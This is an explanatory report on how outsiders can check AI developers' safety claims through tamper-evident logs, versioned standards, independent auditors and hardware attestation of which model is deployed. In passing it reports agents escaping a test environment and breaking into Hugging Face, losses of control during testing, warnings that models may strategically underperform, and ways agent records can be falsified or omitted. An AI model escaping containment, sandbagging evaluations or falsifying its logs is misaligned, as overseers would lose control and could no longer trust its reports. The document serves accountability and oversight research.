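# Checking AI safety claims: tamper-evident logs, versioned public standards and independent auditors

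## What has to be checked, and why a developer's word is not enough

AI companies publish many safety claims, which are statements that their systems or their own conduct meet some condition of safety. A company may claim that its chatbot treats users in distress with care, that its newest model gives no real help to someone planning an attack, or that its engineers test risky systems under close supervision. Users, insurers, investors and governments rely on such claims but mostly cannot check them. People have proposed three main remedies: records that nobody can alter unnoticed, public standards with fixed and numbered versions, and auditors who check claims against evidence and a standard and do not answer to the company selling the product.

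### Three kinds of claim

Some safety claims concern how a product behaves when people use it. These are claims about frequency, whether or not the company words them that way, because a chatbot answers a great many people and what matters is how often it does the wrong thing. The Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that at least eight US states were already suing OpenAI over its chatbot, ChatGPT, alleging among other things that it had coached people to kill themselves. OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

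Capability claims are about what a model can do. The model is the trained system to which a company adds filters, instructions and an interface to make a product, and several products may use the same model. A capability claim is usually a claim that the model cannot do something, such as carry out a cyberattack by itself, so a single success by someone who tries hard enough refutes it. Transcripts of everyday use are poor evidence for such a claim, because everyday users are not trying to refute it. Tests can also mislead, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, warns that more capable systems may be more likely to underperform strategically.

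A company's own conduct also has to be checked, and nobody can do that by typing into a chatbot. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a supposedly sealed environment got out and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. California sued in November. According to CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of earlier escapes while assuring the public that it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight. OpenAI replies that it has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, and that every major AI lab has found the same one. No court has ruled. The complaint also cites more than 80 losses of control during testing. IBTimes UK points out in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) that this number comes from OpenAI's own reports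 and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

A company can be right about one of these things and wrong about another. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI puts safeguards into the models it releases but omits or removes them while experimenting and training. If the allegation is true, even a favourable, accurate report on ChatGPT's behaviour would not show the public whether OpenAI's experiments and training are safe.

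### An invented chatbot, and what an outsider would need

Consider an invented example in which a company sells a chatbot and publishes a standard for what it must do. Version 1.2 of the standard requires that, in at least 98% of conversations where a user says they intend to kill themselves, the chatbot must give a crisis line in its next reply. The company announces that the chatbot meets this rule. What would someone outside the company need to know whether the announcement is true?

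First, the claim has to be precise enough to be proved false. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement that people can support or challenge with evidence and argument. Its examples range from a developer's promise to follow data usage protocols it has already specified, which someone could catch it breaking, to a promise to act in line with society's interests, which would be hard to refute. The invented rule does well on this test. If the company had announced only that its chatbot "supports users in crisis", it could have defended the claim by pointing to one helpful reply in a thousand.

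Even the invented rule leaves some cases unclear, such as whether "I won't be here by Friday" states an intention of suicide, or whether a telephone number for the wrong country counts as a crisis line. If the company decides these cases after reading the transcripts, it can exclude the awkward ones, with a reasonable-sounding justification each time. It could also change "the next reply" in the rule to "one of the next three replies" and announce a pass against wording that did not exist when the conversations took place. The standard therefore has to be fixed in advance, in a dated and numbered version that outsiders can look up. An audit also needs a fixed standard to reach a definite outcome, such as pass or fail. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that an outside audit has to end in such an outcome, or the people who depend on it cannot act on it.

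The outsider also needs a complete record of what the chatbot wrote. Suppose 1,000 users stated such an intention and 50 of them got no crisis line. Deleting 31 of those 50 conversations would raise the rate from 95% to just over 98%. A tamper-evident log, which is built to reveal any later change or deletion, is meant to rule this out. It is also worth sending the chatbot test messages, but they would only show how it answers those messages today, and the company's claim was about how it answered real users over some past period.

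Finally, the auditor has to be free to report the result. Suppose an auditor reads the complete record, applies version 1.2 and finds a rate of 91%, but the contract lets the company decide what the auditor may publish. If the company blocks publication, the public can't distinguish this from an audit that never took place. *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, an opinion piece in the Financial Express, separates withholding details that would help an attacker, which is justified, from withholding findings to spare the company embarrassment, which is not. It suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise could decide what to withhold. The auditor's conclusion, the reasons for any cuts and the existence of any serious disagreement should all be published.

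Other kinds of claim need the same things. Checking a capability claim requires a stated threshold, a test chosen beforehand, a record of how hard the testers tried, and testers who can publish a bad result. The California case shows what happens to a claim about conduct when these are missing or disputed. "Strict controls" and "constant oversight" are vague, so the two sides can argue over what OpenAI promised before they get to what it did. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. According to Smalley, the complaint describes OpenAI's response to the state's subpoenas as little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state, and points to the technical report it published and the independent one it commissioned. A complete record held outside the company would have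 made this part of the dispute much shorter.

### Who does the checking

A developer can and should check its own claims. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), notes that a company's own staff have the best access to the relevant material and that their methods were, in 2024, more mature than those of outsiders. BSA, a software trade group, told the agency that privacy can also help, because companies that had to publish their internal assessments would examine themselves less thoroughly and find fewer problems.

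A company's safety assessment becomes a problem when no one else checks it. In a 2026 proposal, Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow what they examine, or to sign off early so that a product can launch on time. They also describe how close-knit teams stop voicing doubts even without such pressure. As evidence that outsiders catch problems, they cite tests by British and American government institutes that found safety problems in models before release, which the developers then fixed. The tests are decent evidence of blind spots, but these developers let the testers in and acted on what they found, so the results reveal little about a company that would rather not know.

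Perhaps the best reason for outside checking is that an honest developer that spends heavily on safety cannot prove it by saying so, because a careless rival could make the same claim without spending anything. Brundage and colleagues argue that buyers who cannot tell the two apart will not reward the developer that made the investment. This reasoning does not assume that anyone is biased or careless.

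Outsiders therefore have to be involved, and it matters how independent they are of the developer. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on European AI audits, distinguishes three kinds of audit. The developer's own employees carry out an internal audit, someone under contract to the developer carries out a second-party audit, and an auditor with no contract with the developer carries out a third-party audit in the strict sense. Other papers define the terms differently, which causes confusion. Under the first scheme, a firm that a developer hires to examine its chatbot is a second-party auditor. The same firm is an "external" auditor in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) and an "internal" one in *AI auditing* (2024), which counts any auditor under contract to the company as internal. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) uses "second party" to mean, for example, a customer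 who checks that the seller has kept to the terms of their contract.

The disagreement over words reflects a trade-off between independence and access. An auditor with no contract has no obligations to the company but, as *AI auditing* notes, typically struggles to get the information needed and may face retaliation after publishing. A contract can give the auditor access, but it also gives the company a say over the audit. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it had signed agreements with four outside research groups, which it called independent (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Under the strict definition, they are second-party auditors. Their findings may still be right, but a reader would want to see the agreements.

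### Where the programme came from

Some of the earlier work on making developers' claims checkable took place inside OpenAI. A workshop in April 2019 led to the 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues, several of whom worked there. By then more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders could seldom tell whether an organisation followed its own. The report compares the situation with air travel, where passengers' trust in an aircraft maker depends on the laws, technologies and institutions around it and very little on its advertising.

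The paper groups its proposals under three headings. Institutional mechanisms shape people's incentives and make their behaviour visible. They include third-party audits, "red team" exercises in which testers play the attacker, bounties for finding faults, and sharing information about incidents. Software mechanisms provide evidence about particular systems. One is the audit trail, a traceable log of the steps in a system's operation and possibly in its design and testing. Hardware mechanisms concern the machines, and include secure chips and exact measurement of the computing power a project uses.

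The report modeled its proposal for audit trails on the flight data recorder. Industries such as nuclear power already had standards specifying which records an engineer must keep, but AI had none, so the report asked standards bodies to write some and publish them free of charge. It was more tentative about audits, recommending a task force to look into them, because there were no established techniques for auditing AI systems and nobody had settled who would pay. It also conceded that some important claims cannot be verified at all. OpenAI's summary of the report said the company would be looking to adopt several of the mechanisms.

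Four years later, NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) said that those who release AI systems should be responsible for proving that the systems perform as claimed, for as long as the systems are in use. The agency wanted every audit to check, among other things, whether a system's processes, controls and performance are "as claimed". It favoured independent evaluation alongside self-assessment, and it saw a possible role for voluntary certification, in which an independent body confirms that a system has met criteria set beforehand. It was cautious about compulsory licences, since several commenters feared that these would protect big companies from new competitors. Since those two reports appeared, the debate has moved from whether outsiders should examine the leading developers to on what terms they should do so, and state governments have begun to take disputed safety claims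 to court.

### Where the advocates part company

Nearly everyone in this debate wants more checking than there is now. They differ over what has to come first.

Some would start with records, because nobody can log a conversation or test after it has happened. Others would start with standards, because nobody can judge even a perfect log of the invented chatbot's replies until somebody has written down what a good reply is. OpenAI has pointed to a similar gap, telling NPR that no standards yet exist for evaluations by outsiders working inside a company (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, carried by Boise State Public Radio, 2026).

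People who put the auditor's separation from the developer first think both of these achieve little while the developer chooses the auditor and can block publication of the findings. Others worry more about access, because even an entirely independent auditor may see only what the company shows it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of OpenAI's four new assessors can see the company's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to its employees.

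People who want law to come first reply that a company can withdraw anything it grants voluntarily, and that only a state can compel it to open its files. California's complaint suggests that even a subpoena may not be enough to open them.

Some doubt that audits, or at least current ones, can show that a system is safe. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A simpler version of this doubt applies to the invented chatbot, which could give the crisis line in its next reply every time, pass version 1.2 with a perfect score, and then say something terrible in the reply after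 that.

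## The case for tamper-evident logs

Auditors nearly always start work after the events they are investigating. By the time somebody asks how a chatbot treated suicidal users in March, or when a company's engineers first noticed an escaped agent, most of the evidence sits on the company's own computers. People who would put record-keeping first argue that an auditor can trust only evidence that the company could not have rewritten in the meantime. A court can order a company to open its files, and a good auditor can read them carefully, but neither helps much if someone has already edited them.

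The argument for tamper-evident logs is older than AI safety. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) begins with the laboratory notebook. A scientist who may one day have to prove the date of an invention writes in a notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages and leaves none blank, so that a page added later would show. Anyone can change a digital file without leaving a mark, and Haber and Stornetta wanted to use mathematics to give it the notebook's protection.

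A tamper-evident log commits a company to its record of each conversation as the conversation ends, before the company knows which conversations will matter. After a death or a lawsuit, the company knows which records it has a motive to remove. An honest company also benefits, because it can prove that it has not edited anything. The case extends to AI agents, which act through tools such as email and code. For these agents, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) invokes an old rule of computer security that a system that cannot prevent a compromise should at least record it reliably.

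### Tamper-evident, not immutable

The owner of a disk can always overwrite or destroy it, however the data is arranged, so the labels "immutable" and "tamper-proof", which people often give to tamper-evident logs, are overstatements. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, call it impractical to prevent an untrustworthy operator from destroying or altering records in its custody. They aim only to guarantee that others can detect it.

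A tamper-evident log reveals a change only if someone outside the company kept a summary of the log from before the change and someone compares that summary with the current log. Crosby and Wallach note that if nobody examines the log, nobody can detect tampering. Outsiders therefore still have to trust a company that keeps its log entirely to itself, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also points out.

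### Hashes and chains

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from data of any length. SHA-256, a common method, always gives 256 bits, or 32 bytes. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A computer can calculate a hash almost instantly, but it is not feasible to find two different inputs with the same hash. So an auditor who kept the hash of a transcript can later check whether the company has produced exactly the same transcript.

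Separate hashes would expose an edited entry but not a missing one, since the company could throw away an entry together with its hash. A hash chain prevents this by putting each hash into the calculation of the next. If H stands for the hash method, then:

- h1 = H(entry 1)
- h2 = H(h1, entry 2)
- h3 = H(h2, entry 3), and so on.

Suppose the chain has five entries and an employee edits entry 3, adding a crisis line that the chatbot never gave. The new text doesn't match h3. If the employee recalculates h3, then h4 no longer matches, because it was calculated from the old h3, and fixing h4 breaks h5. Deleting entry 3 or swapping it with entry 4 has the same effect.

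However, the employee can recalculate all the later hashes in well under a second. The new chain is internally consistent but ends in a different hash, so only someone who kept the old h5 can detect the change. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, acknowledges that its own chain has this weakness. It lets operators copy the latest hash to outside storage, because without such a copy nobody could detect a complete rewrite by someone with full access.

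Haber and Stornetta faced the same difficulty. In their main scheme, a time-stamping service gives each customer a signed certificate that contains details of the previous customer's request. Anyone who doubts a certificate can check it against the next customer's, then the one after that. The only attack left is to prepare a fake chain longer than the most suspicious challenger would check. The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995 and prints its current hash in the New York Times, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020). To change past records unnoticed, Surety would have to replace the newspaper in every library that keeps it.

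### Merkle trees and short proofs

Hash chains are slow to check because, to show that one entry belongs to a long chain, the operator has to supply data for every later entry. Crosby and Wallach estimate that proving the presence of one event in a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes with a hash chain. Their prototype, which uses a Merkle tree, needed 3 kilobytes.

A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. With eight entries it looks like this:

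```
                    top
             /               \
         h1234               h5678
        /     \             /     \
      h12     h34         h56     h78
     /  \    /  \        /  \    /  \
    h1  h2  h3  h4      h5  h6  h7  h8
```

Here h1 to h8 are the hashes of the eight entries, h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 together, h1234 is the hash of h12 and h34 together, and the top hash covers all eight entries. Editing entry 5 changes h5, h56, h5678 and the top hash.

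The operator signs the top hash together with the number of entries and the time. Outsiders need to keep only this signed summary, and the signature prevents the operator from later disowning it.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. Say a user has a copy of entry 5 and the auditor has the signed summary. The operator supplies h6, h78 and h1234. The auditor hashes the user's copy to get h5, combines it with h6 to get h56, combines that with h78 to get h5678, and combines that with h1234. If the result equals the signed top hash, the auditor knows that entry 5 is in the log exactly as the user has it, without having seen any of the other seven entries.

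The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, so doubling the log adds only one hash. For a log of 2^20 entries (about a million), the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log since an earlier summary. Suppose the auditor kept the summary from when the log had six entries, with the top hash H(h1234, h56). The log now has eight entries, and the operator supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The auditor recalculates the old top hash from the first two hashes and the new one from all three. If both results match the summaries, the first six entries are unchanged. If someone had altered entry 3, h1234 would be different, and no single value of h1234 could match both summaries.

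Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) had already added trees to time-stamping. Crosby and Wallach shortened the proofs between successive states of a growing log. In 2009, their prototype recorded 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 if another machine did the signing.

### Split views and witnesses

An operator can still keep two logs and show them to different people, which is called a split view. Suppose the company behind the invented chatbot keeps one log with all 1,000 crisis conversations and another that leaves out 31 of the chatbot's failures. Users who ask about their own conversations get proofs from the full log, while the auditor sees the shorter one. Both logs have valid signatures and pass every test described so far.

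A user and an auditor can catch an operator showing them different logs by comparing the signed summaries they received. If the summaries come from different logs, the operator cannot supply a consistency proof between them, and its signature on both is evidence against it. But most users will never be in contact with the auditor, so someone has to arrange the comparison.

Each witness keeps the last summary of the log it saw. Whenever the operator publishes a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof and countersigns only if the proof is valid. Users and auditors then accept only summaries with enough countersignatures. With five witnesses and a minimum of four signatures, two conflicting summaries would need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. Witnesses handle only hashes and counts, so a university,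 a regulator or even a competitor could serve as one without reading anyone's conversations.

Certificate Transparency is the working precedent for tamper-evident AI logs. When a browser opens a bank's website, it relies on a certificate from a certificate authority, a firm that vouches that the site belongs to the bank. A careless or hacked authority can vouch for an impostor. Public logs built on Merkle trees let the bank look for certificates it never requested. *Right to History* (2026) reports that this system now covers billions of certificates.

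*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, lets anyone who has seen a log's signed timestamp for an entry later demand an inclusion proof, which shows that the entry is in the log. An operator's failure to provide one is evidence of misconduct. The document doesn't specify how people should exchange summaries of the log to expose split views, in which the operator shows different versions of the log to different people. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for recording the work of AI agents, fills this gap with witnesses who countersign.

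The precedent shows that the method works on a very large scale, but it works partly because organizations such as banks have a strong reason to look for their own names in a public log. Nobody has a comparable reason, or any right, to read other people's conversations with a chatbot, so AI logs would depend more on witnesses and appointed auditors.

### What an entry should hold

A log is only useful to an auditor if its entries contain what the published standard asks about. For the invented chatbot, an entry might look like this:

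| Field | Example | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2026, 22:14:07 UTC | To place the reply in the audited period |
| Model identity | Release name and hash of the model file | To tell which model the result applies to |
| Standard version | 1.2 | To apply the rule in force at the time |
| Input | Hash of everything the model received | To decide whether the rule applied |
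| Output | Hash of the reply the user saw | To decide whether the reply met the rule |
| Safeguard and decision | Self-harm filter 3.1: flagged, crisis line added | To tell a failed filter from one that never ran |

The logged input should include the company's hidden instructions and the earlier messages, since these also shape the reply. The model identity is only the company's claim unless something else proves which model ran. A company could also change a rule and keep the old version number. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) addresses this by recording a hash of the policy's exact text alongside its name and version.

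Log entries for AI agents need to be longer because agents act as well as answer. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that an IETF draft on agent identity requires a log to record what an agent asked to do, but does not require the details that determine the effect, such as the recipient of an email. A log could meet that minimum without showing an auditor whether the agent wrote to the firm's lawyer or to a newspaper.

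Scientists, company researchers and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 went further, drawing up ten principles for managing AI agents. Under one of them, authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, both during its work and afterwards. The group asks developers to log the agent's inputs, tool use, outcomes and reasoning, including the plans it rejected and the influence of information it looked up. It asks organisations that deploy agents to make these logs tamper-evident, protect them and monitor them for signs of trouble. Where several agents work together, whoever coordinates them must keep the records coherent. A record of an agent's reasoning is useful, but what the model wrote while working may not be the real cause of what it did.

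### Receipts and their cost

If the chatbot's software sends a reply before writing the log entry, a crash in between leaves the user with an unrecorded reply. Beshane argues that cryptography cannot remove this gap. The system has to wait until the record is safely on disk before it sends the reply, or its operator has to admit that the record may not survive.

Beshane's August 2026 prototype builds this choice into a signed receipt. The program checks a request against a policy, gives the decision the next number in sequence, writes a record and returns the receipt, which states whether the record had reached permanent storage. If a write fails, the program stops, because carrying on would leave a gap in the numbers. A separate process later gathers the records into Merkle trees, signs each tree's top hash and links it to the previous one. Anyone who kept a receipt can then challenge the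 operator to produce the matching record and an inclusion proof.

Beshane measured the cost on an Apple M4 Pro computer with four parallel workers and prompts of 2,048 bytes:

| What the program does before answering | Median delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the policy and records nothing | 0.0009 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Signs a receipt while the record may still be in memory | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
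| Waits until the record's data are on disk | 16.0 ms | 240 |
| Waits for a full synchronisation of the file | 16.0 ms | 244 |

Sixteen milliseconds is negligible compared with the seconds a chatbot takes to write a reply. The limit on volume matters more. At 240 requests a second, the program could handle about 21 million a day, and extra workers did not raise that limit because it numbers one record at a time. A large service would need to run many such logs in parallel or save several records in one disk operation, which Beshane did not measure. Auditing is fast by comparison. The program sealed 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds, and checking an inclusion proof took about four millionths of a second.

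These results come from one machine and one simple text-matching policy. Beshane acknowledges the limits and also reports that the released prototype did not reproduce the speed advertised for an earlier version of the system. The receipts do not prove that the model or the policy ran as stated. An operator with the signing key could still leave out requests before sealing them, or show different logs to different people unless outside witnesses compared the logs.

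### Conversations that never reach the log

The measures described so far protect entries only once they are in the log. If the company deleted 31 failures from a finished log, anyone with an earlier summary could detect the deletion, but if the company's software had never recorded those conversations, the chain would be intact and the summary would not reveal the omission. This is the main objection to relying on tamper-evident logs, and some designers openly accept it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), for example, lists completeness as something it does not try to provide.

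Zhao gives a short proof that the problem is unavoidable when the audited party writes all the records. The proof compares two possible histories of the same month. In the first, an agent sends two emails, both with a person's approval. In the second, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of its log. The log is identical in both histories, signatures included, so an auditor who reads nothing else must reach the same verdict in both. The claim "every email had approval" is true only in the first, so the auditor can never confirm it from that log, however good the log's cryptography. Refuting the claim is easier, since it takes only one authentic email and a complete list of approvals that does not include it.

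Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested the point on harnesses, the programs that run AI agents and usually write the record of what the agents did. They added a hash chain to one harness and made it falsify its records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never wrote. The chain passed verification all 28 times. They also found incomplete records when nobody had set out to falsify them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, ran as released and still saved records without some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. It had rejected replies that contained several calls at once and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections.

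*Mandato* (2026), another design for controlling agents, claims that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator. Zhao's argument implies that this is possible only for actions that pass through Mandato's checkpoint.

The company could be required to record each reply before sending it and to give the user a receipt. This works best if someone else enforces it. Major browsers reject a website's certificate if it comes without signed timestamps from Certificate Transparency logs, so a certificate from an authority that skips the logs is nearly useless to the website that bought it. A business that reaches a model through its own software could likewise refuse any reply without a receipt. But ordinary chatbot users mostly have only the company's own app, so the company would have to enforce the requirement on itself.

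Sequence numbers also help, because a dropped entry leaves a visible gap. In *HANSARD* (2026), an architecture for investigating what AI agents did, independent recorders number the entries on each channel. The software must assign each number before anyone can decide to drop the entry. *HANSARD* acknowledges that a conversation that bypasses the recorder never gets a number and so leaves no gap.

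A better remedy is a second record that the company does not write. Zhao describes a hypothetical case in which a signed agent log contains three emails and the mail gateway's log contains four. Dai and colleagues built a similar second record, a ledger outside the harness that logged the harness's traffic with the model and the processes the harness started. They set their rules before 84 new runs, then compared the two records. The comparison exposed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms about fabricated text in the 84 untouched records.

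That result is impressive, but it assumes that whoever runs the ledger is honest. Dai and colleagues checked the ledger against the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls, and every copy matched. This check would not be independent if the same company made the model, ran the chatbot and kept the log. The company's payment processor or network supplier might count messages, but a total alone could not reliably reveal a few missing conversations. If the chatbot holds 10 million conversations, 31 missing ones are 0.0003% of them, and dropped connections alone could cause a larger mismatch, so the records have to match item by item.

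An auditor can also plant conversations. Its staff chat with the product while posing as ordinary users, keep their own copies, and later demand an inclusion proof for each conversation. If the company drops 5% of log entries at random, 60 planted conversations give the auditor about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one missing. If the company drops only 1%, the auditor needs about 300 planted conversations for the same chance.

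A company with something to hide would drop only crisis conversations in which the chatbot broke the rule, rather than random entries. If an auditor planted 60 conversations about recipes, all of them would stay in the log. Planting 60 crisis conversations would be more likely to reveal the deletions, but the chatbot fails in only 50 of every 1,000, and the company drops 31 of those 50. Each planted crisis conversation therefore has a 3.1% chance of being dropped. All 60 would stay in the log about 15% of the time, and the auditor would need to plant 96 to reduce the chance of missing the deletions to 5%.

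Even this assumes that the company can't identify the auditor's accounts, which may stand out because they are new, very active and unusually articulate. Planting conversations is still worth doing because it costs little, and a company that selectively drops records can't be sure which of its angry or desperate users are auditors who kept copies of their conversations.

### Privacy and erasure

Keeping a log of what people tell a chatbot in a crisis is dangerous. EU data protection law also gives people a right, with exceptions, to have a company erase their personal data, but an append-only log is designed to make erasure easy to detect.

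The usual answer is to log only hashes and keep the text elsewhere. A plain hash isn't enough, because people say predictable things. Someone who obtained the log could hash a list of likely sentences, such as "I want to die", and look for matches. Beshane gives the same warning about any field with few possible values. To prevent this, the software mixes a long random number, called a salt, into the text before hashing and stores the salt with the text. Once the company deletes both, nobody can test a guess against the hash, but the hash stays in the log and every proof still works. Users who kept their own text and salt could still prove what the chatbot told them.

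*aiAuthZ* does something similar with encryption. When the retention period ends, the system clears the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps the entries, and adds a record of the erasure to the chain. It is still possible to prove that each decision was made and what its outcome was. A regulator might still treat what is left as personal data, especially if the entry includes a time and an account number, and cryptography cannot settle that question.

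Erasure also gives a company an acceptable explanation for missing evidence. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 crisis conversations have had their text erased, and that the chatbot gave a crisis line in 970 of the remaining 980. The company could announce a rate of 99%, but if all 20 missing conversations were failures, the rate would be 97%, below the 98% that version 1.2 requires. The auditor can see that 20 texts are missing, and can report a range of 97% to 99% or ask why users in crisis requested erasure more often than others. It would be better for the auditor to examine the conversations before routine deletion, so that only deletions requested by users would have to be accounted for afterwards.

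### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records should help people spot risks, monitor a system once it is on the market and oversee its operation. Article 19, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.

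Neither article mentions tamper evidence, so a provider could keep an ordinary, editable log file for six months and satisfy the wording of both. The group that met in Singapore described tamper-evident records as part of a baseline that regulators around the world are converging on, which is a generous reading of the EU's text. Zhao adds that Article 12 doesn't say which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them.

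The dates when the duties start have also changed. According to Zhao, after an amending law of July 2026, Article 12 applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. A general-purpose chatbot like the invented one would probably fall outside both groups.

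Technical standards may require more than the Act does. In September 2026, an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. The IETF draft on agent identity already requires tamper-evident audit records, but it is unfinished and, as Zhao notes, creates no legal duty.

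## Proving that the audited model is the one in use

An auditor with a complete, tamper-evident log of a chatbot's replies still has to trust the company about which model wrote them. The company's own software records the model's identity in the log, and a valid signature doesn't show that this entry is correct.

An audit examines one particular system. Suppose an auditor tests the invented chatbot in March and finds that it gives a crisis line in 98.6% of the relevant conversations, enough to pass version 1.2 of the standard. The auditor tested one set of weights (the billions of numbers a model learns in training) with certain settings, one system prompt (the company's hidden instructions) and one self-harm filter. In April the company switches to a compressed copy of the weights that costs less to run, and shortens the system prompt. It keeps the product's name and still quotes the March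 result, which may no longer hold.

The model in use can differ from the audited one by accident or on purpose. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) mentions that staff can deploy the wrong version by mistake. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider could save money by covertly replacing the model a customer paid for with a cheaper one. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds that a service routing requests between models could do the same, and that an attacker could tamper with the text on its way to the user.

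Outsiders can check replies for signs that the provider has swapped in a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, scores how plausible each reply would be if the advertised model had written it, allows for legitimate differences in settings, and counts the replies that remain implausible. TokenRhythm reports that this works even when a provider sends only a small share of requests to another model. However, the result is only statistical evidence, which the provider can dispute. Three other techniques aim for something closer to proof.

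### What an identity hash has to cover

The simplest method is for the company to publish a hash for each snapshot (a fixed state of the system it deploys) and include it in the model's name. The auditor's report then cites the hash, and users can compare it with the hash that comes with the model's replies.

A hash of the weights alone would miss most of the changes the company made in April. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists the numerical precision, the hidden prompt and the reasoning budget among the things that customers cannot check. For the invented chatbot, the hash would need to cover at least these:

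| Component | How a change could affect the crisis result |
|---|---|
| Weights and their precision | A compressed copy may miss indirect statements of intent |
| System prompt | Someone deletes the line about crisis numbers |
| Settings for randomness and reasoning | Replies vary more, or the model reasons for less time |
| Filters and their thresholds | A higher threshold lets more messages through unflagged |
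| Routing rules | Short messages go to a smaller model |
| Software that runs the model | A length limit cuts off the reply before the crisis line |

The company can hash each component separately, combine the hashes in a Merkle tree and publish the root hash. It could then prove that it had changed only the system prompt, without showing anyone the prompt. Some of the model's input differs from user to user, such as the date or notes from earlier conversations. The hash can cover the rules for inserting this text, but not the text itself.

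A new hash shows that something changed but not whether the change matters, since correcting a typing error alters the hash as thoroughly as replacing the model. The larger problem is that a company can publish the hash of one snapshot and run a different snapshot. Outsiders can at least rerun a prompt and compare the replies if the weights are public, but if the weights are secret, verification requires special hardware or mathematics in addition to the hash.

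### Sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed part of a computer whose contents the computer's owner cannot read or alter while it runs. Schnabl and colleagues use enclaves to let a developer and an auditor work together without trusting each other. Their procedure goes roughly as follows:

1. The enclave starts, and the chip measures it by hashing the firmware and the program inside.
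2. The program creates a fresh pair of encryption keys. The chip signs an attestation containing the measurements and the public key, using a signing key that cannot leave the chip.
3. The developer and the auditor check the signature against the chip maker's public key. They also compare the measurements with those of the published program, which anyone can rebuild from its source code.
4. The developer encrypts the weights for the enclave, and the auditor encrypts the test. The developer therefore cannot train the model on the questions, and the auditor cannot copy the weights.
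5. The program runs the test. The chip signs an attestation that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

A second enclave then serves users. It fetches the audit's attestation, hashes the weights it receives and stops if they differ from the audited ones. Each reply comes with an attestation linking the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit score.

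Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves using Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, which they compressed to 4 bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation, and compared the results with those of the 16-bit version on a GPU, the kind of processor that usually runs AI models.

| | Enclave, 4-bit model | GPU, 16-bit model |
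|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Correct knowledge answers | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.6% |

Most of the extra cost came from running the model on ordinary processors, which multiplied the price by about 22. The enclave roughly doubled it again, so the prices in the table differ by a factor of 48. Schnabl and colleagues think that GPUs with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times.

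The design also lets a developer have a compressed copy of a model audited while serving the full model, provided an attestation shows that the copy was made from the full model. The two are not interchangeable, because their scores on the knowledge test differed by 7.5 percentage points.

The toxicity rates look closer, but they are based on only 12 and 13 toxic replies out of 500, too few to show that the versions behave alike.

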